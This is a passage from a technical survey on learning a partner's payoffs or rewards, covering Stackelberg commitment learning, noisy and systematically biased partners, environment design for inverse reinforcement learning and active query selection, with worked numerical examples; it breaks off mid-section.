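Each action of a perfect partner is the best response to some region of possible commitments, and the learner has to find these regions. *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, 2009) gave the first method. It needs more responses as the smallest region shrinks, and can need on the order of $2^{mL}$ if each payoff has $L$ binary digits. *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* (Peng, Shen and colleagues, 2019) removed the exponential dependence on $L$ by checking the corners of the regions, and proved that no method can avoid an exponential dependence on $m$ in the worst case.

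Their proof places one partner action near a corner. The partner takes it only if the learner spreads its probability almost evenly over one particular half of its actions, and the learner earns a large payoff only when the partner takes it. A strategy that works for one half does not work for any other, so the learner may have to try them all. If the learner has $m$ actions, there are 252 possible halves for $m = 10$, 184,756 for $m = 20$ and about 138 billion for $m = 40$.

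Comparing this exponential bound with the formula for noisy partners exaggerates the benefit of noise, because the formula gives the number of responses needed to estimate payoffs accurately, and accurate estimates do not always lead to a good commitment. In the game with the hidden action, that action beats its closest rival by at most $1/m^6$, so for $m = 10$ the inducibility gap is at most one millionth. Wu and colleagues' guarantee would then require hundreds of trillions of noisy responses, while 252 perfect ones are enough. If the margin is $1/m^6$, the number of noisy responses needed grows only as a power of $m$, but by the same rough arithmetic it stays above the number of perfect responses until $m$ is around 100.

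Small games can also be hard if the partner's payoffs vary between a few unknown types. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) proves that, for payoffs with $L$ binary digits, a learner that sees only actions can have a total regret of order $2^{2L}$ over about $2^{2L}$ rounds, even with a fixed number of actions and types. With $L = 10$, that is about a million rounds.

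### Three strategies for a security game

Knowing the structure of the partner's payoffs can remove the difficulty even when the partner responds perfectly. In a security game, a defender divides its guards among $n$ targets and an attacker chooses one to attack. The attacker's payoff depends only on how well the defender protects the chosen target. Peng and colleagues' algorithm needs on the order of $n^3L$ perfect responses to learn such a game, and *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) reduced the dependence on $n$ to nearly linear.

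Three defence strategies are enough to learn a noisy attacker's payoffs. Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues (2016), in *Three Strategies to Success*, assume that the attacker's payoff from target $t$ is $w_t p_t + c_t$, where $p_t$ is the probability that the defender protects it. With $n$ targets, there are $2n$ unknowns, or $2n-1$ after setting one constant to zero. Each strategy gives $n-1$ equations, so two strategies give one equation too few, and a third is needed.

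The strategies must differ enough to give every target three clearly different levels of protection. If we plot any target's protection against that of a fixed reference target, the three points also must not lie close to a line. The learner has to repeat each strategy many times, but unlike a search for best-response regions, this method doesn't require it to try commitments that look bad.

In the 2016 simulations with 8 to 16 targets, about 2,000 attacks per strategy reduced the error in the predicted attack probabilities to 0.02 or less. Randomly chosen strategies needed far more data because they were often too similar. Haghtalab and colleagues also used two sets of experiments with people, with only 30 to 50 attacks per game. Learning from the three most different strategies predicted the attacks better than learning from the three most similar ones in 19 of 22 games in one set and 7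 of 8 in the other. The samples were small and the team ran no statistical tests on them, but the results support choosing strategies that differ.

### Too random or too careful

The benefit of noise disappears at both extremes of β. For two options, a single response carries an amount of information about the gap equal to $\beta^2 p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the better option. (*Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* derives the general version, in which a covariance matrix replaces $p(1-p)$.) When β is near zero, the partner hardly reacts to value. When β is very large, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero, and the learner waits a long time for a mistake. For a gap of 0.25, the formula gives:

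| β | How often the partner takes the better option | Responses needed for a standard error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53% | 161,000 |
| 2 | 62% | 10,600 |
| 8 | 88% | 1,500 |
| 16 | 98% | 2,200 |
| 40 | 99.995% | 138,000 |

For any given payoff gap, a partner is most informative when they take the better option about 92% of the time. A larger gap requires a smaller β to produce that rate, so no single β is ideal for a whole table of payoffs.

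Wu and colleagues saw both effects in their 2022 simulations. Their algorithm PURE plays each of the learner's actions with certainty, counts the responses and estimates the payoff table from the counts. In random ten-by-ten games with β between 0.5 and 16, it learned more slowly when β was small, and its early estimates were more erratic when β was large. PURE clearly outperformed a learner that spread the same number of responses over 100 to 10,000 random commitments, which left too few responses per commitment to estimate the response probabilities.

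A variant, PURE-Exp, looks for commitments whose responses fall almost entirely on one action. It replaces each with an equal mixture of the original commitment and a random one, then restarts the count. The mixture may bring the values of the partner's options closer together, making mistakes more frequent. This helped with more careful partners, but the gains faded as β rose further and the partner became almost perfect.

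More recent theory covers games in which both players are noisy and have opposite interests. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) notes that a payoff table of all zeros is consistent with any equilibrium between perfect players. Noisy play rules this table out unless both players choose uniformly at random. For known β and payoffs that are weighted sums of known features, *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives an exact rank condition for recovering the payoffs. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) proves that the learner can recover both the payoffs and an unknown β if the rank condition holds, play is not uniform and the learner knows the overall size of the feature weights. In the paper's simulations, assuming a size up to ten times too large or too small barely affected the estimated relative importance of the features.

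### Systematic biases in longer tasks

People also depart from perfect choice in systematic ways. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) asked in *Human irrationality* whether such biases can help a learner that models them correctly. They simulated each partner by changing one part of the equation for optimal values. Some partners planned only a few steps ahead or discounted the future too steeply. Others were too optimistic, misjudged their control over random events, had a distorted view of gains and losses, or cared mainly about the best moment of an experience. Their Boltzmann partner differs from both models described earlier because it allows for its own future mistakes when it evaluates an action.

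The first tests used 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions. Every bias except the distorted view of gains and losses had at least one strength that let the learner infer the reward better after 30 observed steps than it could from a perfect partner. Strong optimism helped most, followed by treating all possible outcomes of an action as almost equally likely, and then by Boltzmann choice with β = 10. This ranking compares each bias at its best strength, and many other strengths made inference worse.

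A bias helps when it makes behaviour depend more on the reward. In a small grid, one prize was worth 4 and a closer one was worth either 0 or 1. A perfect partner always took a detour to the larger prize. A partner who planned only five steps ahead went for the closer prize when it was worth 1, and so revealed the prize's value.

The same thing happened in a driving simulation, where the learner had to work out which of four weights a driver placed on keeping up speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into the next lane in much the same way under all four weights, so the learner's geometric average probability for the true weight stayed at 0.25. It rose to 0.44 for a driver who planned five steps ahead and to 0.50 for one who planned three, because these drivers went off the road to overtake when they put enough weight on speed.

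Much of this extra information was not needed for the merging task. A second inference method recovered a reward from the seven-step driver that had a cosine similarity of only 0.35 to the true reward, compared with 0.999 for the three-step driver. Still, a car that optimised the recovered reward scored 0.86 for the seven-step driver and 0.94 for the three-step driver, on a scale where driving straight ahead at constant speed scores 0 and the best trajectory scores 1. The difference in the accuracy of the recovered rewards could matter more if the learner later had to act in a different environment.

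Chan and colleagues also prove that a Boltzmann-rational partner can be arbitrarily more informative than a perfectly rational one. In their example, one action gives a reward of $\theta$, a positive whole number, and the other gives a reward of zero. A perfect partner always takes the first action, whatever $\theta$ is, while a Boltzmann partner takes it with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta\theta})$, which is different for every $\theta$. But the proof assumes that the learner sees these probabilities exactly. At $\beta = 8$, a partner with $\theta = 1$ makes a mistake about once in 3,000 choices, and one with $\theta = 2$ about once in nine million, so a learner that sees only actions would gain very little from the noise.

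Modelling a partner's bias wrongly can harm the learner's estimates more than modelling it correctly could improve them. When the learner treated every partner as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, its estimates were sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. For example, a short-sighted partner may take a small nearby prize because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. The learner then concludes that the large prize is worth little more than the small one. The model does not have to be exact, though. Assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength often gave better results than assuming Boltzmann choice, and so did mistaking one kind of short-sightedness for another.

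A learner can also use mistakes without fully modeling how they arise, if it knows roughly how much reward they lose. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) show in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* that observing imperfect demonstrators alongside an optimal one can greatly reduce the set of feasible rewards. If an expert goes east, the learner knows only that east is at least as good as north. If an amateur goes north and the learner knows that this choice loses at most 0.1 in reward, then east is better by no more than 0.1. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) extends the approach to groups that include no optimal demonstrator. It assumes that the stated limits on the demonstrators' losses are correct; a limit that is too low could rule out the true reward.

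## Choosing which policy or environment to present

Suppose a prize is either east or north of the cart, and the learner considers the two equally likely. The learner can present one of two floor plans and will see only the partner's first push. In the first plan, the only open door leads to a corridor that serves both places, so the partner's first push is the same wherever the prize is. In the second, the partner should push east if the prize is east and north if it is north, and they do so with probability 0.88, which corresponds to $\beta = 4$ and a gap of 0.5 in value between the two pushes.

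We can measure the learner's uncertainty by the entropy of its belief, which is 1 bit for two equally likely possibilities. The first floor plan leaves the entropy at 1 bit, so the push gives no information. In the second, either response leaves the learner 88% sure of one place. The entropy is then $-0.88\log_2 0.88 - 0.12\log_2 0.12 \approx 0.53$ bits, so the push gives 0.47 bits of information. Presenting the second floor plan again would add only 0.21 bits on average, because the first response makes the next one easier to predict.

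This average reduction is the expected information gain of a query. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to a Boltzmann-rational partner who responds with a whole trajectory. For an environment $e$,

$$\mathrm{EIG}(e) = \mathbb{E}_{r}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \mid r,e}\left[\log p(\tau \mid r, e) - \log p(\tau \mid e)\right],$$

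where $r$ comes from the learner's current posterior, $\tau$ is a trajectory that a partner with that reward might produce, and $p(\tau \mid e)$ is the trajectory's probability averaged over the posterior. Every commitment induces an environment, so the same score also ranks policies.

The second term in the brackets keeps the learner from counting randomness as information. If both doors in a third floor plan led to dead ends, the partner would push east or north with equal probability wherever the prize was. The push would be unpredictable, but it would provide 0 bits of information about the prize's location because both hypotheses assign the same probability to each direction.

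To estimate the score, the learner samples rewards from its posterior, works out the partner's policy for each one in the candidate environment, and simulates trajectories. It then compares each trajectory's probability under the reward that produced it with its average probability under all the sampled rewards. With 100 candidate environments and 50 sampled rewards, this means solving 5,000 planning problems before each query. If the environments vary continuously, the learner can't try them all. *CRED* (2026) designs environments for questions that ask people to compare two behaviours. It searches the possible environment settings with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the scores found so far to choose the next one to try.

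### Separating a few hypotheses

A simpler score is available when the learner has only a few hypotheses. In *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games* (Ward, Yu and colleagues, 2023), the learner commits to a path for one or more vehicles, and the partner responds with a path of their own. The partner has a separate goal, which is to track some function of the learner's path without too much effort. Their choices follow a continuous version of the entropy-regularised model, so under hypothesis $i$ their position and velocity at step $t$ have a Gaussian distribution with mean $\xi^i_t$ and covariance $\Lambda^i_t$. The learner chooses its path to maximise

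$$\min_{i<j}\; \sum_{t} \left(\xi^i_t - \xi^j_t\right)^\top \left[(\Lambda^i_t)^{-1} + (\Lambda^j_t)^{-1}\right] \left(\xi^i_t - \xi^j_t\right),$$

which is the distance between the two hypotheses that are hardest to tell apart.

Apart from a constant factor and terms that the learner's path can't change, this distance is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences in both directions between the two predictions at each step. A KL divergence is the average amount by which an observation shifts the log-odds towards the true hypothesis. In the second floor plan above, a push shifts the log-odds by 2, towards the truth with probability 0.88 and away from it with probability 0.12, so the KL divergence is about 1.5.

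Ward and colleagues simulated two games, each with three hypotheses. In the first, the learner controlled three rovers and had to work out which one its partner was chasing. Its optimised paths sent the rovers in different directions and reduced the error in the learner's probabilities by orders of magnitude compared with random paths. In the second game, a driving assistant suggested a path to a driver who might go slower than, faster than or at the suggested speed. Here the optimised suggestions were clearly better only after the first six seconds, partly because the edges of the road left the learner few paths to choose from.

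The method doesn't use the learner's current probabilities, so the learner may choose its path to distinguish between two of the three hypotheses even when the evidence has nearly ruled out both. Ward and colleagues also note that their method doesn't account for the possibility that the partner is deceiving the learner.

### The environment where the current estimate would do worst

Information gain counts every fact about the reward equally, including facts that would never change a decision. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead choose environments by how much the learner's uncertainty could cost. Write $V^{\pi}_{r,e}$ for the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $e$ under reward $r$, and $V^*_{r,e}$ for the best possible value. The learner presents the environment that solves

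$$\max_{e}\; \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{r}\left[V^*_{r,e} - V^{\pi}_{r,e}\right].$$

The expectation over the posterior is called the Bayesian regret of $\pi$, and the whole expression is the maximin Bayesian regret. Because value is linear in the reward, the optimal policy for the posterior's average reward solves the inner problem. An environment's score is therefore the learner's expected loss from acting there on its average estimate of the reward.

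This rule solves the earlier problem of the two side rooms, in which the learner opened one door at a time and never found out which room was better. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the learner thinks that either the west room or the east room is worth 1 per step, with equal probability. If only the west door opens, going west loses nothing under either reward, so the regret is 0, and the same is true of the east door. If a random door opens at each step, someone who knew the reward could earn 8.2, but the learner's best policy earns only 4.1 on average. The regret is then 4.1, the highest of the three, so the learner presents this commitment.

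The algorithm, ED-BIRL (environment design for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning), repeats four steps:

1. Sample reward functions from the posterior.
2. For each candidate environment, find the best policy for the average of the samples and calculate how much it loses, on average, compared with the best policy for each sample.
3. Present the environment with the largest average loss.
4. Observe the partner's trajectory and update the posterior.

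Maze-Maker has far too many candidates for step 2. The learner can open any one of six pairs of doors in each of 392 states, which gives about $10^{305}$ deterministic commitments. Kleine Buening and colleagues also give an approximate method for cases like this one, where the learner can set the transitions in each state separately. The method goes through the states, picks the option with the largest expected loss in each, updates the value estimates, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

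If the maximin regret falls to zero, the average reward is optimal in every environment in the set. Kleine Buening and colleagues don't prove how many rounds this takes. They argue that the rule generally selects environments the partner can solve, because when the partner can't reach anything of value, all policies earn about the same reward and regret is almost zero.

### Mazes and simulated robots

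In the main demonstration of ED-BIRL, from 2024, a simulated partner had to reach one of three goal squares while avoiding lava. Goals were worth 1 and lava −1, and the learner could add, remove or move obstacles. It saw two trajectories in each maze. After three mazes, ED-BIRL had located all three goals and most of the lava. A learner that used the same maze three times found only the nearest goal. Random mazes didn't reveal all the goals either, even after eight of them in a second version of the task. In these mazes, the partner often had a clear route to the same goal as before, and sometimes the obstacles walled them in.

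For larger tasks, Kleine Buening and colleagues replaced the posterior with a collection of separate reward estimates, one from each environment. They tested this version on a continuous maze and three simulated robots whose bodies and gravity could vary. Every learner saw 50 trajectories. The table gives the average performance of the learned rewards in ten new environments, with standard errors, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the expert:

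| Task | Environments chosen by regret | Environments chosen at random | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 |
| Hopper | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 |
| Swimmer | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 |

These results are better evidence for using several environments than for choosing them carefully. Both multi-environment methods scored higher than the single-environment method in every task, although random choice was only very slightly ahead in the continuous maze. Choosing by regret beat random choice in two tasks and did slightly worse in the other two. With five to ten runs per task, none of these differences is much larger than the noise. In Swimmer, copying the expert's behaviour scored 130, higher than all three methods.

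The method is also slow, because the number of policies the learner must optimise grows with the square of the number of rounds. Five rounds on one robot took between half a day and a full day on a single machine.

### How fast a passive learner improves

The benefit of choosing environments depends on how well a learner does without choosing. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour analyse a learner that watches $n$ trajectories in one environment, assuming an entropy-regularised partner and a reward that is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. They prove an upper bound on the squared error in the weights, suitably measured, that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The same rate holds for the KL divergence between the partner's trajectories and those that the learned reward predicts, provided some choice of weights explains the partner exactly. Earlier bounds for the fitted loss shrank only in proportion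 to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

When transitions are deterministic and the model is correct, the average KL divergence approaches $d/(2n)$ as $n$ grows. With ten features and 1,000 trajectories, that is 0.005. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that, in this case, no method can improve on the rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors.

A passive learner therefore quickly learns whatever its environment reveals. But the proof assumes that the environment reveals something about every direction of the weights. If it doesn't, the result applies only to the directions it does reveal.

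### Information as curvature

Villin and colleagues, including Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, extend this analysis to a learner that chooses its environments and give the first guarantee of its kind for rewards that must transfer. They fit the weights $\theta$ with the convex loss described earlier, which is the best value achievable under $\theta$ minus the value of what the partner did. The more sharply this loss curves around its minimum, the more precisely the data determine $\theta$. If changing the weights in some direction hardly raises the loss, many values along that direction fit almost equally well.

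Only the first part of the loss is curved, so the curvature in environment $e$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the optimal value:

$$M_e(\theta) = \nabla^2_\theta V^*_e(\theta).$$

For a direction $v$, the information matrix $M_e$ gives a number, $v^\top M_e v$, that measures how strongly the partner's policy would react if the reward changed along $v$. It is zero for potential shaping and for changes to states that the partner can't reach. In a single choice between two actions, the curvature along the gap in their rewards is $\eta\,p(1-p)$, where $\eta$ is the inverse temperature and $p$ is the probability of the better action. Apart from a factor of $\eta$, this is the same measure of information by which moderately noisy partners were the most useful.

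Information matrices from different rounds add up. After $k$ rounds the learner has $M_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} M_{e_i}$, and it scores each environment by how much it would add in the direction where it would help most, relative to what the learner already has:

$$g_k(e) = \max_{v}\; \frac{v^\top M_e\, v}{v^\top M_k\, v}.$$

For example, suppose there are two unknown prizes. Maze A tests the first prize against an empty room, maze B tests the second against an empty room, and maze C tests the two prizes against each other. For simplicity, assume each visit adds one unit of information about the difference it tests. After nine visits to A and one to B, the scores are 1/9 ≈ 0.11 for A, 1 for B and 1/9 + 1 ≈ 1.11 for C, so the learner chooses C. The scores of B and C then both fall to 0.53, because the visit to C also gave information about the second prize.

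These scores come from the statistical theory of optimal experimental design. A G-optimal design minimises the largest uncertainty in any prediction, and a D-optimal design minimises the volume of the region of plausible parameters. Villin and colleagues' guarantee also holds if the learner replaces the maximum in $g_k$ with the trace, which sums the gains over all directions, or with $\log\det(I + M_k^{-1/2} M_e M_k^{-1/2})$, which measures how much the region would shrink. When the learner's belief is roughly Gaussian and transitions are deterministic, the expected information gain in bits is approximately half of this log-determinant, taken in base 2. For maze C, this gives 0.54 bits.

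### From information to performance

A learner that maximises information could waste its time on facts that never matter. Villin and colleagues rule this out by proving that, once the estimate is accurate enough, the loss from acting on the learned reward in environment $e$ is at most

$$g_k(e)\,\rho_k^2,$$

where $\rho_k$ is the radius of the region of plausible weights and is the same for every environment. The environment that offers the most information is therefore also the one where the guarantee on performance is weakest. A direction that has no effect on behaviour in any available environment adds nothing to any score.

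The difficulty is that the information matrices depend on the true weights, which the learner doesn't know. It has to calculate them at its current estimate, and an early estimate could be badly wrong. The algorithm therefore has two phases:

1. In the warm-up, the learner cycles through all the environments in turn (a round-robin) and then fits the weights.
2. In the active phase, it calculates every environment's information matrix at the current estimate, presents the environment with the highest score, observes $m$ trajectories and fits the weights again.

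After $n$ rounds, with high probability, the loss in every environment in the set is at most of order

$$\frac{d_*\, d_U}{n\,m},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $d_U$ is the number of directions of the reward that the set as a whole reveals. The effective dimension $d_*$ equals $d_U/\eta$ when transitions are deterministic and can be larger when they are random, because luck then adds noise to the data. The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up. For a round-robin that never stops, the corresponding bound has the number of environments in place of $d_U$. If 100 environments together reveal ten directions, active selection improves the bound by a factor of ten.

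The result depends on several assumptions:

- The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and both the features and the weights have known limits on their size.
- The partner follows the entropy-regularised model exactly, with an inverse temperature that the learner knows. A perfect partner is not covered.
- The learner chooses from a finite set of environments with finitely many states and actions, and it knows their transition probabilities.
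- The warm-up lasts until the estimate is reliable but takes up no more than half of the rounds.
- The number of trajectories per round is at most $\eta d_* H^2$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode.

The last condition is easy to meet. With deterministic transitions and 100-step episodes, it allows at least 10,000 trajectories per round, which helps when the environment is hard to change. The warm-up condition is much harder to meet. In the experimental settings of Villin and colleagues, with $\eta = 20$, 100-step episodes and one trajectory per round, it would take more than ten million rounds even if only one direction of the reward were unknown. They describe the condition as conservative, and in their experiments they gave the warm-up a third of the budget instead.

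For an environment outside the set, the bound has a second term for the loss from directions that the set doesn't reveal. Only a different set of environments can reduce that loss.

### Twenty trajectories instead of a hundred

The first experiments used random environments with 20 states and five actions. The learner had ten environments to choose from and saw 100 trajectories, one per round. When all ten revealed the same things about the reward, choosing between them made no difference. Villin and colleagues also built sets in which the environments differed from one another to a similar degree, and sets in which some were much more distinctive than others. They then measured the worst loss over 1,000 new environments:

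| How the learner chose | Evenly diverse set | Unevenly diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain from the start | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Warm-up, then information gain | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Maximin Bayesian regret | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Round-robin | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| One environment throughout | 0.182 | 0.244 |

In the evenly diverse sets, the active learner visited the environments about equally often, so it did little better than the round-robin. In the uneven sets, it concentrated on the most distinctive environment and on those whose rewards transferred well to the others, but its remaining loss was still substantial. A learner that copied the partner's behaviour in one environment, without inferring any reward, lost 0.200, about as much as the round-robin.

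The second experiment used sets of 100 mazes with 49 cells each. The partner earned a reward for waiting in any of three goal cells. Without a warm-up, active selection needed 20 trajectories to reach the worst-case loss that the round-robin reached with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60. Active selection also beat maximin regret with much less computation. Choosing the next maze by regret requires solving more planning problems as the number of mazes and the number of past rounds grow, while the information rule reuses policies the learner has already computed to fit the reward.

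The theorem doesn't explain this advantage, because it guarantees an improvement over the round-robin only when the set contains more environments than $d_U$. The reward in the maze experiment had 49 × 5 = 245 weights, one for each action in each cell. On the last step of an episode, only the immediate reward counts, so the partner's choice shows how the reward differs among the five actions in that cell. One nearly empty maze can therefore reveal close to 49 × 4 = 196 directions, and the set has only 100 mazes.

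The warm-up also did not help, although the proof relies on it. In the unevenly diverse sets, the loss on the training environments rose steadily with the share of rounds spent on the warm-up. Spending a third of the rounds on it raised the loss by about 15%, and using the round-robin throughout roughly tripled the loss. Villin and colleagues suggest that the active rule may not need a warm-up because it already starts with environments that reveal new directions.

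They also tried choosing all the environments in advance. The learner had no responses to learn from, so it calculated every information matrix as if the reward were zero and the partner moved at random. In the random environments, the best version of this method did as well as the adaptive learner, with a loss of 0.126 on new environments after training on the uneven sets. In the mazes it did worse than the round-robin, probably because a partner who moves at random behaves very differently from one who walks to a goal and waits there, so the learner poorly estimated what each maze would reveal.

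### Why the learner chose mazes without a reachable goal

The active learner often presented mazes in which the partner couldn't reach any goal. This conflicts with the reasoning behind maximin regret. Kleine Buening and colleagues criticised random mazes partly because some are unsolvable and so "yield no information at all".

A partner who is walled into a single cell reveals almost nothing about their reward function. If only the goals are closed off and the rest of the maze is open, the partner wanders at random, which shows that none of the cells they can reach is better than the others. Suppose that waiting in one of those cells were worth 0.1 more than any other action. At $\eta = 20$, a partner in that cell would be about seven times as likely to wait as to make any given move, even on the last step. An episode of random wandering is therefore good evidence that many cells contain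 no hidden reward. In a solvable maze, the partner tends to head for a goal and stay there, so the learner finds out less about the cells off the route.

The two rules are also more similar than this disagreement suggests. Bayesian regret depends on the learner's beliefs, and the learner doesn't know where the goals are. If it thinks a reachable cell might contain a reward, an open maze has positive regret even when all the true goals are closed off. The regret falls to zero only once the learner is confident that nothing it can reach is worth a detour.

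These choices were frequent partly because about a third of the mazes in each of Villin and colleagues' sets were unsolvable. The simulated partner also followed the assumed model exactly, so it wandered for 100 steps when there was no goal it could reach. A person might give up or keep testing the walls, and the learner would misread either response. The experiments also scored only the final reward estimate, so the learner faced no penalty for an episode without a reachable goal, whereas in a shared task the pair would get no reward from it.

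## Choosing which situations to ask about in a fixed environment

A learner can't always change the environment. A robot setting someone's table can't alter how plates and cups behave, but it can choose a situation and ask the person what they would do in it. In the model, the transitions stay fixed and the learner picks the partner's starting state. The partner then demonstrates a single action or a whole trajectory. Trajectories may be easier to give because people aren't used to working out the best action in a single state without its context (Cui and Niekum, 2018).

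The learner will later do the task alone, so regret here means how much less value its policy achieves than the best policy. Unless stated otherwise, the partner follows a softmax over optimal Q-values, and the learner knows $\beta$.

### Asking where the partner is hard to predict

*Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lopes, Melo and Montesano, 2009) proposed the first selection rule, now known as policy entropy. The learner samples rewards from its posterior and calculates how likely the partner would be to take each action in a state under each sample. For each action, it sorts these probabilities into equal bins, such as ten bins of width 0.1, and computes the entropy of the distribution over bins. The state's score is the average of these entropies over the actions, and the learner asks about the state with the highest score.

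In one simulation, the partner wanted to be as close as possible to the point 0.15 on a line from −1 to 1. The learner asked about 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, which is roughly a binary search. On a 15-by-15 grid where only the position of the goal was unknown, it needed about a third as many answers as a learner that chose its questions at random. But on a 10-by-10 grid where every cell had its own unrelated reward, choosing the questions gave no apparent advantage, because an answer about one cell revealed too little about the others.

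Policy entropy also counts uncertainty that makes no difference to what the learner should do. Suppose $\beta = 2$ and the learner can ask about two cells, each with two possible pushes:

- In cell A, east is certainly better than north, by either 0.5 or 2.5 with equal probability. The partner therefore goes east with probability 0.73 or 0.99. These values fall in different bins, so the entropy is 1 bit.
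- In cell B, each push is independently worth 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1. The partner goes east with probability 0.5 if the two are equal, and 0.88 or 0.12 if they aren't. The entropy is 0.86 bits.

The learner asks about cell A, where it already knows what to do, and not about cell B, where it has a 9% chance of choosing the worse push.

This example adapts one from *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Bajgar and colleagues. In their version, the gap in cell A is 4 or 6. The partner goes east with a probability above 0.999 in either case, so both probabilities fall in the same bin, and a learner using ten bins would correctly ask about cell B. The failure does occur, but only with smaller gaps than theirs.

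### Asking where the learner could lose the most

A more direct approach is to ask the question whose answer should improve the learner's policy the most. Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2011), in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*, calculated this gain by updating the belief and finding the new best policy for every possible question and answer. On a grid with 441 cells, four actions and 2,500 possible rewards, this takes 1,764 updates before each question. Their method chose the best first question at all four discount factors they tried. At $\gamma = 0.2$, choosing questions by policy entropy did about as well as choosing them at random, because policy entropy ignores how soon the learner would need each answer.

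However, the method looks only one question ahead. Suppose the learner is 90% sure that east is better than north, and the partner chooses the better push with probability 0.88. If the partner pushes north, the probability that east is better falls to 55%, and the learner still goes east. The expected gain from one question is therefore zero, even though two pushes north would make the learner go north. In the 2011 experiments, policy entropy overtook the method on the fourth and fifth questions at $\gamma = 0.99$.

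In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) use a measure of potential loss that takes less computation. The learner finds the best policy for the most probable reward. For each state, it then calculates how much this policy would lose under each sampled reward if the task started there, and takes a high percentile of these losses, such as the 95th, as the state's value-at-risk. The learner asks about the state with the largest value-at-risk and stops once every state's value-at-risk is below a chosen limit.

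The stopping rule is a useful addition because policy entropy doesn't show when the learner's policy is good enough. In simulations of a robot learning where to put a vase or a spoon, the 95th percentile stayed above the largest placement error that Brown and colleagues measured. In a gridworld with sparse rewards, asking random questions took 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring the worst loss below 0.01.

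Value-at-risk can attribute a loss to the wrong state. In another example from Bajgar and colleagues, the partner makes two choices in a row. The first gives a reward of +2 or −2 and the second +10 or −10, and the learner doesn't know which action gives which reward in either choice. A wrong first choice loses 4 and a wrong second choice loses 20. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the 90th percentile of the loss is 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22 from the first state and 20 from the second, so the learner asks about the first.

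If the task is equally likely to start in either state, the expected regret is 10.5. Knowing the first choice would reduce it only to 9.5, while knowing the second would reduce it to 1. The mistake wastes just one question, though, because once the learner knows the first choice, the percentile there drops to 18 and it asks about the second. Bajgar and colleagues consider value-at-risk a strong option, and it did well in their experiments.

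### The jail cell

Kweon, Hwang and Park proposed a rule in 2023 for choosing where a whole trajectory should start, and it has a worse failure. The learner predicts the partner's actions from its current belief, calculates the entropy of the predicted choice at each step, and adds up the entropies along the trajectory. It then starts the partner where the expected total is highest.

Bajgar and colleagues tested this rule, called action entropy, on a six-by-six grid with a goal and three kinds of terrain (mud, water and lava) whose penalties the learner had to learn. One corner was a jail that the partner could never leave. All five actions have the same effect there, so a Boltzmann-rational partner chooses uniformly at random, which gives the highest possible entropy, $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits, at every step. The learner therefore started every demonstration in the jail and learned nothing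 about the terrain. Two rules based on information gain led to an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs.

The problem can also occur without a jail. In a cell where three actions are equally good and the learner knows it, the entropy of the partner's choice is 1.6 bits. In a cell where the learner is unsure which of two actions is better, the entropy is at most 1 bit if the partner rarely takes any others. A learner that maximises action entropy will therefore choose the first cell over the second, however often it has already asked about the first. Expected information gain avoids this problem because it doesn't count the partner's randomness as information.

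### Information about the learner's own mistakes

It also matters what the information is about. Bajgar and colleagues want a policy that is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that, under the learner's posterior, the probability that the policy's regret is at least $\varepsilon$ is no more than $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, for instance, the learner must be at least 90% sure that the policy's regret is less than 0.1.

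Information about the total regret would be a poor target when choosing questions. Suppose one action is worth 0 and two others are worth +50 and −100, but the learner doesn't know which of those two is which. The safe choice is the first action, since each of the others is worth −25 on average. The learner is then certain that its regret is 50, so no answer can give it information about the regret, and it never asks which action is worth +50.

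Bajgar and colleagues instead compare the learner's action $\pi(s)$ with each alternative $a$ separately:

$$R(s,a) = \max\{0,\; Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,\pi(s))\}.$$

In the example, this is 50 for one of the two risky actions and 0 for the other, so there is something to find out. A three-valued variable $E_{s,a}$ records the result:

- "correct" if $R(s,a) = 0$, so the alternative is no better;
- "approximately correct" if $R(s,a)$ is positive but below $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$;
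- "not correct" if it is at least $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$.

The factor $1-\gamma$ accounts for losses that add up over many steps. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit is 0.01 per step.

The PAC-EIG score of a starting state $s_0$ is the information that a trajectory $\tau$ from there should give about all these variables together:

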